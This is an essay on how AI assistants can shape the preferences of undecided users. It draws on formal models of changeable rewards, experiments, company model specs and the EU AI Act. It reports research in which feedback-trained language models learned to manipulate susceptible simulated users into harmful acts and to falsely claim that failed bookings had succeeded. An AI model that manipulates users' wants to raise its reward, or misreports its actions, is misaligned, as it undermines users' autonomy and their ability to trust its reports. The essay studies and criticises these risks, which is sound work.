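Suppose the woman with three free months keeps to her plan for six weeks. She has finished half the modules, she follows the industry news, and two people from the course have become friends. If the assistant now suggests a second certificate, she will judge the offer as someone who takes courses, which she wasn't in June. She may approve wholeheartedly, but the earlier suggestion helped make her someone who would approve. Her next choice will affect how she judges the suggestion after that.

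The assistant's record of her also changes, and now consists mostly of check-ins about modules. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a scene in which a user works on a report with an assistant, and the assistant treats the user's refusal and continued presence as evidence that the user prefers to finish the report before resting. The paper argues that some drift of this kind would remain even with a rational user and a simple task. It offers no measurements, but the mistake is easy to make, since people often stay in a conversation only because they haven't decided to leave.

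Following suggestions can change what a person wants without harming her. For example, someone might take up running because a friend nagged her, and then come to love it. But if a system's score depends on how a person responds after her wants have changed, the system can raise its score by changing them.

### A user whose wants can change

Most methods for training AI systems treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step to collect rewards. Their version has five parts:

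- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, such as which course the woman has joined.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and mood as well as her preferences.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take, including doing nothing.
- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability that an action at step *t* moves the world and the person from their present states to particular new ones.
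- *R*θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give for that step.

The system's actions can therefore change θ, and the same event can earn different rewards depending on which θ judges it. Before the system can maximise anything, its designer has to decide whose judgement counts. One natural choice is to let the person judge each step as she is at that step, which gives the *real-time reward*:

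*U* = Σₜ *R*θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

*H* is the *horizon*, the number of steps the system plans for. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come close to this objective, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. His rewards depend on his state at the time.

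| Bob's state | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts out with ordinary preferences, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first conspiracy theory. After that he likes such content, and because his current preferences determine the score, the system gains 100 points for each further theory it shows him.

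| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 3 × 10 = 30 | −100 + 2 × 100 = 100 |
| 10 steps | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

A system that plans two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans three or more does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Nobody has to intend this, because it follows from adding up the rewards. If ordinary Bob judged all ten steps, doing nothing would score 100 and showing him the content would score −1,000. If the conspiracy theorist judged them, doing nothing would score −1,000 and showing the content would score 1,000. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*.

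One objection is that the result depends on the ratings chosen. If ordinary Bob rated the idea −10,000, the system would leave him alone for any horizon up to 112 steps, but it would convert him for any longer one. A stronger dislike therefore only increases the horizon needed for conversion. Letting ordinary Bob strengthen his dislike to match the horizon doesn't help either, because the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own rating in reply, and the escalation would never end.

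A harder problem for a simple rule against influence is that the same numbers can describe a case where influence seems good. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She rates a nudge at −100 when tired but at 100 when energised, and in the energised state she wants the trainer to keep nudging her. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the system to leave Bob alone. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the rewards and the transitions can treat them differently.

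### Planning further ahead

After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In Carroll and colleagues' model, planning further ahead can help. A recommender that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait because it brings a higher immediate reward, even though it makes users distrust later recommendations. One that plans further ahead accounts for this lost trust and avoids clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

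Bob's case is the opposite, because he is safe when the horizon is two steps but not when it is three. A longer horizon also lets a system learn in training to influence people in ways that take many steps to work, such as building a habit. Extending the horizon could therefore stop an assistant from flattering people but also reward slower kinds of influence.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person has two cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If her average reward per step after being influenced is higher than the best average available without influence, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by influencing her.

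### Serving the wishes a person started with

The system could instead judge every step by the preferences Bob starts with, even if they later change. This protects him if he doesn't believe conspiracy theories at the start, because the best policy is then never to show them to him. But if he already believes them, the best policy is to keep showing them and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the system's record of his wishes now and then wouldn't necessarily free him, because he would express the same wish for as long as he remained a believer.

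In their more ordinary example, Charlie comes to a therapy chatbot approving of some unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot trained on his views at that point would encourage the patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Similarly, an assistant that recorded "wants a certificate" in June could still be acting on that in September, even if the user no longer wants one.

Acting on a person's initial wishes can also change those wishes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. If every step is judged by his original preferences, the assistant does best by making him a poet and keeping him one. But once he is a poet he dislikes the life, and by his new preferences each step is worth −10.

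### Eight rules and where they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose judgement should count. The table gives the best policy under each rule for an ordinary Bob and for Derek.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | It pays to make people easier to please |
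| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | It can lock people in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | The system can't help people develop beyond that |
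| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | It often allows no action at all |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Later costs don't count, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers right | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to pick the right version |
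| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | It often allows no action at all |

The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles final reward, because a person rates a reply after reading all of it, when it may already have swayed them. If each reply counts as one step, the method also resembles myopic reward, because the training doesn't account for anything after that reply.

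ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and the letters stand for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy π passes only if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(do nothing), for every θ in Θ

where EUθ is the expected total reward as a person in state θ would judge it. In other words, no version of the person may consider the policy worse than having no system at all. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

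Only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward reliably leave both men alone, but they also leave Diana on the sofa. This is a drawback because some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to change people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

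### A person with no starting preference

Carroll and colleagues assume that every version of a person has a definite set of rewards, which is not true of someone with an undefined goal. Suppose the woman were asked in June, and again in September, to rate two ways of spending the summer (the numbers are invented).

| Who judges | Certificate | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| The woman in June | 0 | 0 |
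| The woman in September, after the course | 10 | 2 |
| The woman in September, after the walk | 2 | 10 |

She has no preference in June, so initial reward can't decide between the summers. Final reward can't either, because each summer scores 10 once she has lived it. Any small extra reward can therefore break the tie. If the certificate brings a few more return visits and the developer gives those visits any weight, the system will choose the certificate.

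Even using zeros for her is generous, because she is undecided rather than indifferent. She also lacks the initial objection that protected Bob for a while. If his first reaction had been 0 instead of −100, showing him the content would have yielded 0 + 100 = 100 over two steps, against 20 for doing nothing. Influencing him would then have beaten doing nothing from the second step instead of the third. A strong objection can protect someone for much longer.

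The cautious rules depend on a comparison with doing nothing, and it's unclear what that would mean for her. She asked a question, so an assistant that didn't answer would also affect what she did next. Carroll and colleagues concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. Calculating the natural shifts reward requires knowing what she would have wanted by September without the assistant, which nobody can observe. *HorizonBench* (2026) measures how people's preferences normally change. In 13 weeks, about the length of her summer, 160 people completed seven surveys, gave 83,024 ratings and reported whether events they had planned took place. Data like these can show how much change is ordinary, but not which way her preferences would have changed.

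Another approach is to limit the change, whatever its direction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", with separate limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in total and in a single step. For preferences expressed as probabilities, it suggests measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 1 for sets with nothing in common. Such a limit would protect decided people better than undecided ones. Moving someone from certainty about walking to certainty about the certificate is a shift of 1, while moving someone evenly split between the two to certainty about the certificate is a shift of only 0.31. With a limit of 0.5, an assistant couldn't reverse a settled choice, but it could make an undecided person certain.

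### Whether later approval is enough

The simplest test would be to ask the woman in September whether she is glad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a similar test, that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives an example where this test works. Luke has heart disease and often forgets to take his medicine. He is glad when his doctor texts him reminders, because they help him do what he already wanted to do.

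Mary, another of Sunstein's examples, has no prior preference between health insurance plans. If the default is the cheap Bronze plan, she prefers it and has no interest in switching, but she would prefer the more expensive Gold plan if that were the default. Thomas is unsure about an operation and follows his doctor's advice, whatever it is. Both will say they are better off whichever way they are nudged, so their approval can't show which nudge was right.

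The test still has some use in ruling out suggestions that people dislike afterwards. If the woman looks back in September and regrets taking her course, the suggestion failed. If she is glad she took it, that shows only that earning the certificate was one of perhaps several ways to spend the summer that she would have been glad of.

Approval at one moment can also mislead when people do have prior preferences. Bob approves after his conversion but would have been appalled before it, while Derek approves of poetry beforehand and regrets it later. Carroll and colleagues describe a stricter test from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which people must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Bob's and Derek's cases both fail this test. The first half of the test doesn't apply to the woman, because she had no view in June. If it were enough that she had no objection in June,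 nearly any sensible plan that she later enjoyed would pass.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and changes what they care about. Her main example is becoming a parent. A childless person can't fully know what parenthood will be like, and may have quite different priorities as a parent, so their present preferences are a poor basis for the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that love changes people gradually. Smiling at a stranger, or having coffee or dinner with them, isn't transformative, but someone looking back over decades together finds that the relationship has changed them radically. A summer of daily check-ins could work in the same way on a smaller scale, without the woman deciding on any particular day to become an accountant.

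Some philosophers think Paul overstates how little people can know, arguing for example that caring for a much younger sibling tells someone a good deal about parenthood. The woman is in a better position still, because courses are familiar and she can talk to people who have taken this one. Pettigrew also argues that people can choose rationally by weighting and combining the values of their past, present and future selves, and by learning how similar choices have changed other people. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves as other people. Pettigrew's weighting would also be hard to apply here, since the woman's June self would add little to the total and the choice would rest on selves that the choice creates.

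*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that Sunstein's test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare may settle some cases. Sunstein had also suggested looking at what informed people choose when nobody steers them. A company could get some of this evidence by following up the people in its randomised tests months later. If more people in one group would make the same choice again, that difference would be informative, even though each person's answer partly reflects the path they took. But a suggestion that is unusually good at changing what people want would also score well.

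Suppose a woman with no settled goal comes to love accounting after an AI system suggests it. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will cost him his ideals. He tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. The woman had no such commitment to abandon, so nobody has lost anything by the change, whatever she may think of how the system chose the suggestion.

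### What happens when models train on users' ratings

Bob is hypothetical, and his case shows only that influence can be the best policy in theory. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would find such policies. Micah Carroll worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

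The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling others that it had made bookings when the booking tool had failed.

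In one of the four settings, the simulated users had something like an undefined goal, because they were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they did it, they enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the users went ahead. The loop here is that the advice changed what users did, which changed how they judged the next reply. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice always brings a good experience.

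They also tested what happens when most users can't be swayed. In therapy-like conversations, they gave 2% of the simulated users backgrounds suggesting gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and had them reward harmful encouragement. The other 98% had independent characters and gave sensible ratings. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

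Two remedies worked only partly. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect because advice against a trip can be good advice.

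The experiment involved no real users, and its models were small even for 2024, although versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. It also didn't confirm the prediction about planning further ahead, because training became unstable with horizons of up to ten steps and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. Commercial developers also combine ratings with other signals. OpenAI's flattering update is the closest known commercial case, though it flattered users in general.

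Evidence from real people is more limited. Anderson and colleagues cite a news account of a user whose speculative late-night chat grew over several days into an all-consuming story. The assistant kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency while the user slept and ate badly. A single account can't show how often this happens or whether the same person would have become absorbed in something else.

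*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed nearly 1,000 people through a month of daily AI use. The researchers assigned them personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations and asked at the start and end whom they would prefer to talk to about a personal matter. The share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% overall, and from 82.6% to 72.3% among people assigned personal conversations. Compared with the non-personal group, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group and just over twice as high in the open-ended group, after adjusting for initial preferences.

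Here, what people wanted changed after they followed a routine that someone else set. This change directly reinforces the loop, because a person who takes her next personal question to an AI will get her next suggestion from it. The overall shift was small (*d* = −0.12), and about three-quarters of the participants still preferred a human at the end. The question was about whom to confide in, which is easier to measure than whether a person's goals for the next three months have changed.

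## How an assistant can respond to an undecided user

Refusing to suggest anything would not have helped the woman with three free months, who had asked for an idea. About a fifth of the people who open ByteDance's assistant leave without typing anything, and people listing their own objectives miss nearly half of them until they see them written down. Ram and colleagues conclude from their review of 198 systems that users with no settled goal benefit from seeing options, because reacting to something is easier than describing what does not yet exist.

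Another argument is that an assistant can't stay out of the choice even if it tries. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make this argument in *Nudge* (2008) through the example of a woman who runs school cafeterias and finds that children take more of whatever is at the front. She has to put the food in some order. She could arrange it to make the children best off, arrange it at random, favour the suppliers who offer the biggest bribes, or try to copy what the children would choose on their own. But what they choose depends on the order, so she can't simply copy it, even though that option sounds the most respectful.

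An assistant influences an undecided user even by asking "What would you like to do?", because the question favours whatever the user thinks of first. For someone who left a job in the past week, that may well be another job.

The argument shows that some influence is unavoidable, but not that all arrangements are equally good. Thaler and Sunstein don't claim that they are, since one of the options they list for the cafeteria is taking bribes. A child has more choice at a counter with ten dishes than at a counter with one, whatever order the dishes are in. An assistant's possible replies also differ in how much they leave to the user and how much time and effort they take.

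### Asking before proposing

The usual alternative to a plan is a question. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, treat a question as worth asking when the answer would improve the result. If *h* is the conversation so far, *a* a possible question, *o* the user's answer, *y* the assistant's output and *U* its value to the user, the value of the question is

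V(*a* | *h*) = E[ max over *y* of E(*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*) ] − max over *y* of E(*U*(*y*) | *h*)

where the outer average runs over the answers the user might give. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, and the second is the best it can expect now.

Suppose an assistant thinks the woman is equally likely to want rest or retraining, and that the right plan is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing (the numbers are invented). If it doesn't ask, either plan has an expected value of 5. If she knows which she wants, asking her raises that to 10, so the question is worth 5. Asking whether she prefers her check-in at nine or ten might be worth 0.1. But if she doesn't know whether she wants rest or retraining, she will answer "I'm not sure", the expected value will still be 5, and by this calculation the question was worth nothing.

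M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask valuable questions about pictures. They split each detailed description of a photograph into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. Another model, which had the full description, played the user and answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture and earned a reward for each hidden detail it recovered.

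When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask anything, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had improved the model's questions but not its guesses. The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop asking. When that choice was left to it, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

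The researchers then recruited 76 people for 456 rounds. In each round a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

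The last row compares the image from the person's first prompt with the final one, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The gain roughly doubled but was small in both cases. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote more because the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers. M R and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found this less tiring.

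The participants could look at the photograph the whole time, so they knew what they wanted and had only left things out. The study is therefore good evidence about goals people haven't fully expressed, but hardly any evidence about goals they haven't formed. M R and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with uncertain or evolving preferences. They also suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have conveyed the important things. Someone without a goal may never feel that, or may feel it after one answer because she has nothing more to add.

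### Two questions, two summers

A question can also influence an undecided person in ways the formula doesn't account for. Suppose the assistant asks the woman, "Is there a skill you've been meaning to learn?" She writes that she has always been vaguely curious about accounting, and the assistant finds a course. If it instead asks, "What has tired you out most this year?", she writes that people needed her from eight in the morning until she went to bed, and the assistant suggests the coast.

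Both questions are short, open and polite, and she answers both truthfully. Neither mentions a certificate or a walk, but each directs her attention to one part of her life, and she plans her summer around what she finds there. In the simulated shopping agent, a question about batteries drew attention away from the shopper's existing preference for a good camera. Here the question may help to create the preference. The formula treats *U* as fixed but unknown, so it has no term for a question that changes *U*.

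Ram and colleagues point out that the same follow-up question can help someone state a preference, pass on a fact, or work out a preference she doesn't have yet. They distinguish *diagnostic* questions, which rule out some readings of what the user already means, from *exploratory* ones, which gradually build up an account of what she needs. The woman needs exploratory questions, but most of the evidence above concerns diagnostic ones.

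Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a coach that asks exploratory questions and lets the user do most of the talking. It would occasionally push back, help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want, and set up small experiments with her. The aim is a decision that she will endorse later. Forethought presents this as a rough note and expects the people who would benefit most to be among the least likely to use such a coach, because they would already have to be open to self-examination. Later endorsement is also a weak test for someone whose wants form along the way, because she might have endorsed either choice.

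Asking questions also has drawbacks. A user who wants ideas may leave if the assistant responds with a series of questions, and an exhausted user may find "What matters most to you?" harder to respond to than any suggested plan.

### Offering directions that differ

When a user is undecided about how to spend her summer, an assistant can suggest several plans at once. For each plan, it can give a reason for it, a reason against it, and an easy way to find out whether it suits her.

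| Direction | Reason for it | Reason against it | A trial within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do very little | She may be worn out, and nothing else will go well until she isn't | Empty days make some people miserable | Cancel everything until Sunday |
| Train for other work | Three months is long enough to learn a trade's basics | The fee is wasted if she doesn't want the job | Spend an hour with someone who does it |
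| See people | Her father is nearby and she has promised him two weeks | Other people are busy and have their own plans | Go for two days now |
| Earn money | It would buy a longer break later | She would be working again | Ask one former client |

A row like this is useful mainly because she can reject it. If she reads "Train for other work" and feels dismayed, she has learned something about what she wants more quickly than she would have by answering questions about her values. The reasons also help because they include conditions she can check against her own life ("if she doesn't want the job"), which the twelve-week plan treated as already met.

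The options an assistant offers have to differ from one another, and training for clicks alone can make them more alike, as Baidu found. Four courses in four subjects would look like a choice, but offering only courses would already settle whether the user should take one.

This method also steers the user, since a different set of candidates would have led her to a different goal. The table leaves out options such as going abroad or having a baby. If she picks one row and the assistant generates four variations on it, as several of the creative tools in their review do, the second round offers only versions of her first choice. The order matters too, as Banchio and colleagues showed with their model of a company that decides only what to present first. The assistant also writes the reasons, so it can favour a row by giving it a livelier sentence. Adding a blank fifth row and changing the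 order of the rows between users would help a little with the missing options and the order effect.

For someone who already wants to retrain, three of the four rows are unnecessary reading. Ram and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should offer dissimilar options while the user is undecided, ask about details once she has a direction, and ask for confirmation when she has a firm target that the system might have misread. Most of the systems they reviewed use a single method throughout. It would be hard for a system to tell which state the user is in, and she may not know either.

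### Marking who proposed what

By week six, the woman may no longer remember that the certificate was the assistant's idea. Ram and colleagues warn of *induced intents*, where people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own. Few of the systems they reviewed record whether an idea came from the user or the system. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool in which the user and the system build a map of problems and solutions together, and each item's fill shows which of them added it.

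An assistant should also mark how firmly the user holds a goal. It could be quite sure that she is interested in accounting while she is only toying with the idea, and Ram and colleagues want systems to keep the assistant's confidence separate from the user's commitment. A likely but tentative wish would call for a preview or a suggestion, and the assistant would be justified in acting, for example by enrolling her, only if the wish were firm. She could also mark a goal as provisional herself, or commit to one part of a plan and leave the rest open.

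Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose a lasting record of goals that both the user and the AI can consult. The researchers work at Microsoft and have office work in mind, though they think the idea could extend to education or health. Each goal's entry covers the intended outcome, who is responsible, who else is involved, when, where, why and how. "Why" links the goal to a broader one and "how" links it to smaller ones. The record also shows whether the user stated the goal or the system proposed it, and keeps a history of changes. In their illustration, goals the user has endorsed have solid outlines and goals the system has inferred have dotted ones.

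For the woman, part of such a record might look like this.

| Goal | Where it came from | How firm | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks with her father | She mentioned it | Firm | She promised him |
| Finish the certificate | The assistant proposed it, and she replied "looks good" | Tentative | |
| Check in every day at nine | The assistant's default | Not discussed | To finish the certificate |
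| Sleep better | The assistant inferred it from messages sent at 2 a.m. | Unconfirmed | |

The empty cell beside the certificate is the useful one, because it would show the assistant what to ask about before it counts another module. Molinaro and colleagues treat missing information as a sign that a goal may need more thought. The record would also keep the assistant from treating six weeks of check-ins as evidence that she wanted the certificate all along.

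Their article is a proposal and reports no trial of the whole design. The closest evidence covers only parts of it. Most of the ten students who looked at a CoTrace analysis of their own chats found something they hadn't noticed, and people act more on goals they wrote than on goals a model wrote for them. Molinaro and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which monitoring progress made people more likely to reach their goals. That supports using the record to help her get things done, but for the same reason the record could help her finish a course she never wanted.

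Such a record has considerable drawbacks. Goals change, and asking her to approve every update would be a nuisance, while updating the record silently would defeat its purpose. An assistant would infer many entries from documents, meetings and messages, which show what she did in her old job but give little evidence of what she will want next. An employer would also like to see a full, dated account of someone's aims, and Molinaro and colleagues worry that such records could end up defining and monitoring what workers should pursue. Filling in seven fields per goal also puts a lot of pressure on someone who is still working out what she wants, and Molinaro and colleagues add that exploratory work may need goals that stay deliberately vague.

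One proposal that would be easy to adopt is to count the discovery of a more important goal as a good result when judging whether an AI system helped, even if the user finished fewer tasks. Under that rule, dropping a course after two modules could be a success if the user had found a more important goal.

### Ending the reply when it is finished

The last line of each reply helps keep an undecided user on a path. An assistant can stop once it has answered, and offer more only if the offer follows from something the user has said and tells her plainly what she would get. OpenAI went partway when it cut back the teasers, a change its *Model Release Notes* describe as an improvement in "follow-up tone". But it had also wanted fewer "dead ends", and the two aims conflict because some users welcome a reply that simply stops while others find it a dead end.

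Plain endings also bring the company fewer return visits, as in the invented test of two replies. And some check-ins are worth having. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could pause from time to time to reflect with the user, as people do in close relationships. The value of a check-in would depend largely on the question. A message that "Module seven is ready" brings her back to the course, but she would have a chance to leave it if the assistant asked once a month, "Do you still want to do this?"

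### Keeping options open

A more ambitious idea is to train assistants to increase what people are able to do, without guessing what they want. Researchers call the quantity *empowerment*, and *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) defines it as the mutual information between someone's actions and the future states of their surroundings, which measures how much their choices determine what happens next. In the simplest case, where each available action reliably leads to a different outcome, a person's greatest possible empowerment is

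log₂ (number of outcomes she can reach)

If in June the woman could reach eight different situations by September, she has 3 bits of empowerment. If she spends her savings on a non-refundable course and only two of those situations remain possible, she has 1 bit. An assistant that valued empowerment would point her to a course she could leave, or tell her to keep the money until she was sure, and it could do this without any view on accounting.

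*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) tested robots and simple software helpers that assist people by giving them more control, without needing to know their goal. In one illustration, a robot that doesn't know where a person is heading can still work out that opening more doors would give that person more control. The study included tests with real users. The method could not outperform a helper that already knew the person's goal, but such a helper isn't available when nobody knows the goal.

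*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, an assistant that maximises a form of empowerment over a long enough period guarantees a minimum average reward for people across the many goals they might have. One assumption is that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value to them). When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they nearly always choose the best action.

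Averaging over goals suits an assistant that doesn't know what the user wants, but it assumes that every user has a goal and tends to act on it. The theorem therefore covers a traveller whose destination the assistant doesn't know, but not one who has no destination and could keep her options open until August without choosing any. Empowerment also undervalues giving up options on purpose. Spending two weeks with her father reduces her options for September, and so does any serious attempt to learn something.

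*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing assistants, mainly for computer code. The assistant should write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the person. The method uses a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of text, then takes the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Multiplied together in turn, they give 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23, so the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the person.

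Filling in predictable lines is sensible in code, because they are usually boilerplate that nobody wants to type. The same method would go wrong for the woman's question, "I have three free months. What should I do?" A course and a side project are among the most predictable answers a model could write, since so many articles about career breaks recommend them. The assistant would decide the purpose of her summer and leave her to choose the module. The method could work here only if the predictions were based on her own choices rather than everybody's, and she has no record of summers like this one.

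### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should treat users, ranks those rules by authority. Neither users nor companies that build on the models can override rules at the highest level, called root. One root rule, "No other objectives", forbids a model to pursue aims beyond its instructions, including "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In the rule's example, a user with little money who mostly wants help with emails asks about upgrading. A model that follows the rule compares the plans and mentions that the free one may be enough.

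The October 2025 wording of that rule lists revenue but not time spent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, also rules out "non-beneficial time-on-site" as an aim. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. It updated the Model Spec again in August 2026, mainly on relationships with teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do.

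OpenAI's guidance on unclear requests is the most relevant to the woman's case. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants a model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate, while avoiding trivial ones. The model should generally assume that the user has the goals of an average, reasonable person and a weak preference for things like self-actualisation and kindness. The twelve-week plan could meet most of this guidance, since an average person who has left a job presumably wants another, and a course fits self-actualisation. But the plan doesn't state its assumption. A short sentence such as "I'm assuming that you want to go back to work" would have given her something to disagree with.

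Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers its general-access models and may not fully fit the specialised ones. Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friend does them good. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude may write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. Claude should also respect people's right to decide matters in their own lives. This guidance addresses the concern more directly than a ban on selling upgrades does. But it relies on what a person would endorse on reflection, and a woman who came to like accounting because of the plan would endorse the daily check-ins.

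Both documents are mainly about how a model should behave in a conversation. A company could still choose one version of a model over another because more people returned to it. The chosen model could follow both documents in every chat, with no aim of bringing anyone back, while the company kept selecting versions that people return to.

### Checking whether a model follows them

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so the gap is worth measuring. Outsiders can measure part of it by sending an assistant the same vague request a few hundred times, with and without the company's system prompt, and counting how many replies give a single plan, state an assumption, offer different directions or end in a teaser. They could also vary a detail that shouldn't matter and check whether the recommended summer plan changes.

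Benchmarks can automate some of the evaluation. One set of tests in *HumanAgencyBench* simulates a student who asks for guidance on a problem but doesn't want to be given the answer. A model scores well if it supplies useful background and leaves the solution to the student. A similar test could simulate a user with an undefined goal and measure how much of it the model fills in. The scoring would need care, because a model could get top marks by answering every vague message with five questions, which would be very frustrating for users.

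Single replies can't reveal a slow drift towards the certificate. To detect one, Sharma and colleagues recommend analysing several conversations with the same person, interviewing users, and running randomised trials. Finding out why a company kept one version and dropped another is harder still, because the answer is in its internal test results. Outsiders would need the company to publish the measures that decided a release, or a regulator with the power to require their disclosure.

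### Where the law stops

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only to systems that meet all of its several conditions.

| What the ban requires | The twelve-week plan |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably not, since the plan is an open recommendation |
| A marked loss of the person's ability to make an informed decision | Hard to show, because she could ask for reasons or look elsewhere |
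| A decision she would not otherwise have made | Quite possibly |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Unlikely, if all she loses is a summer and a course fee |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover ordinary lawful persuasion. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Not knowing what one wants isn't on that list, although someone in serious poverty after losing a job might be covered because of their social or economic situation.

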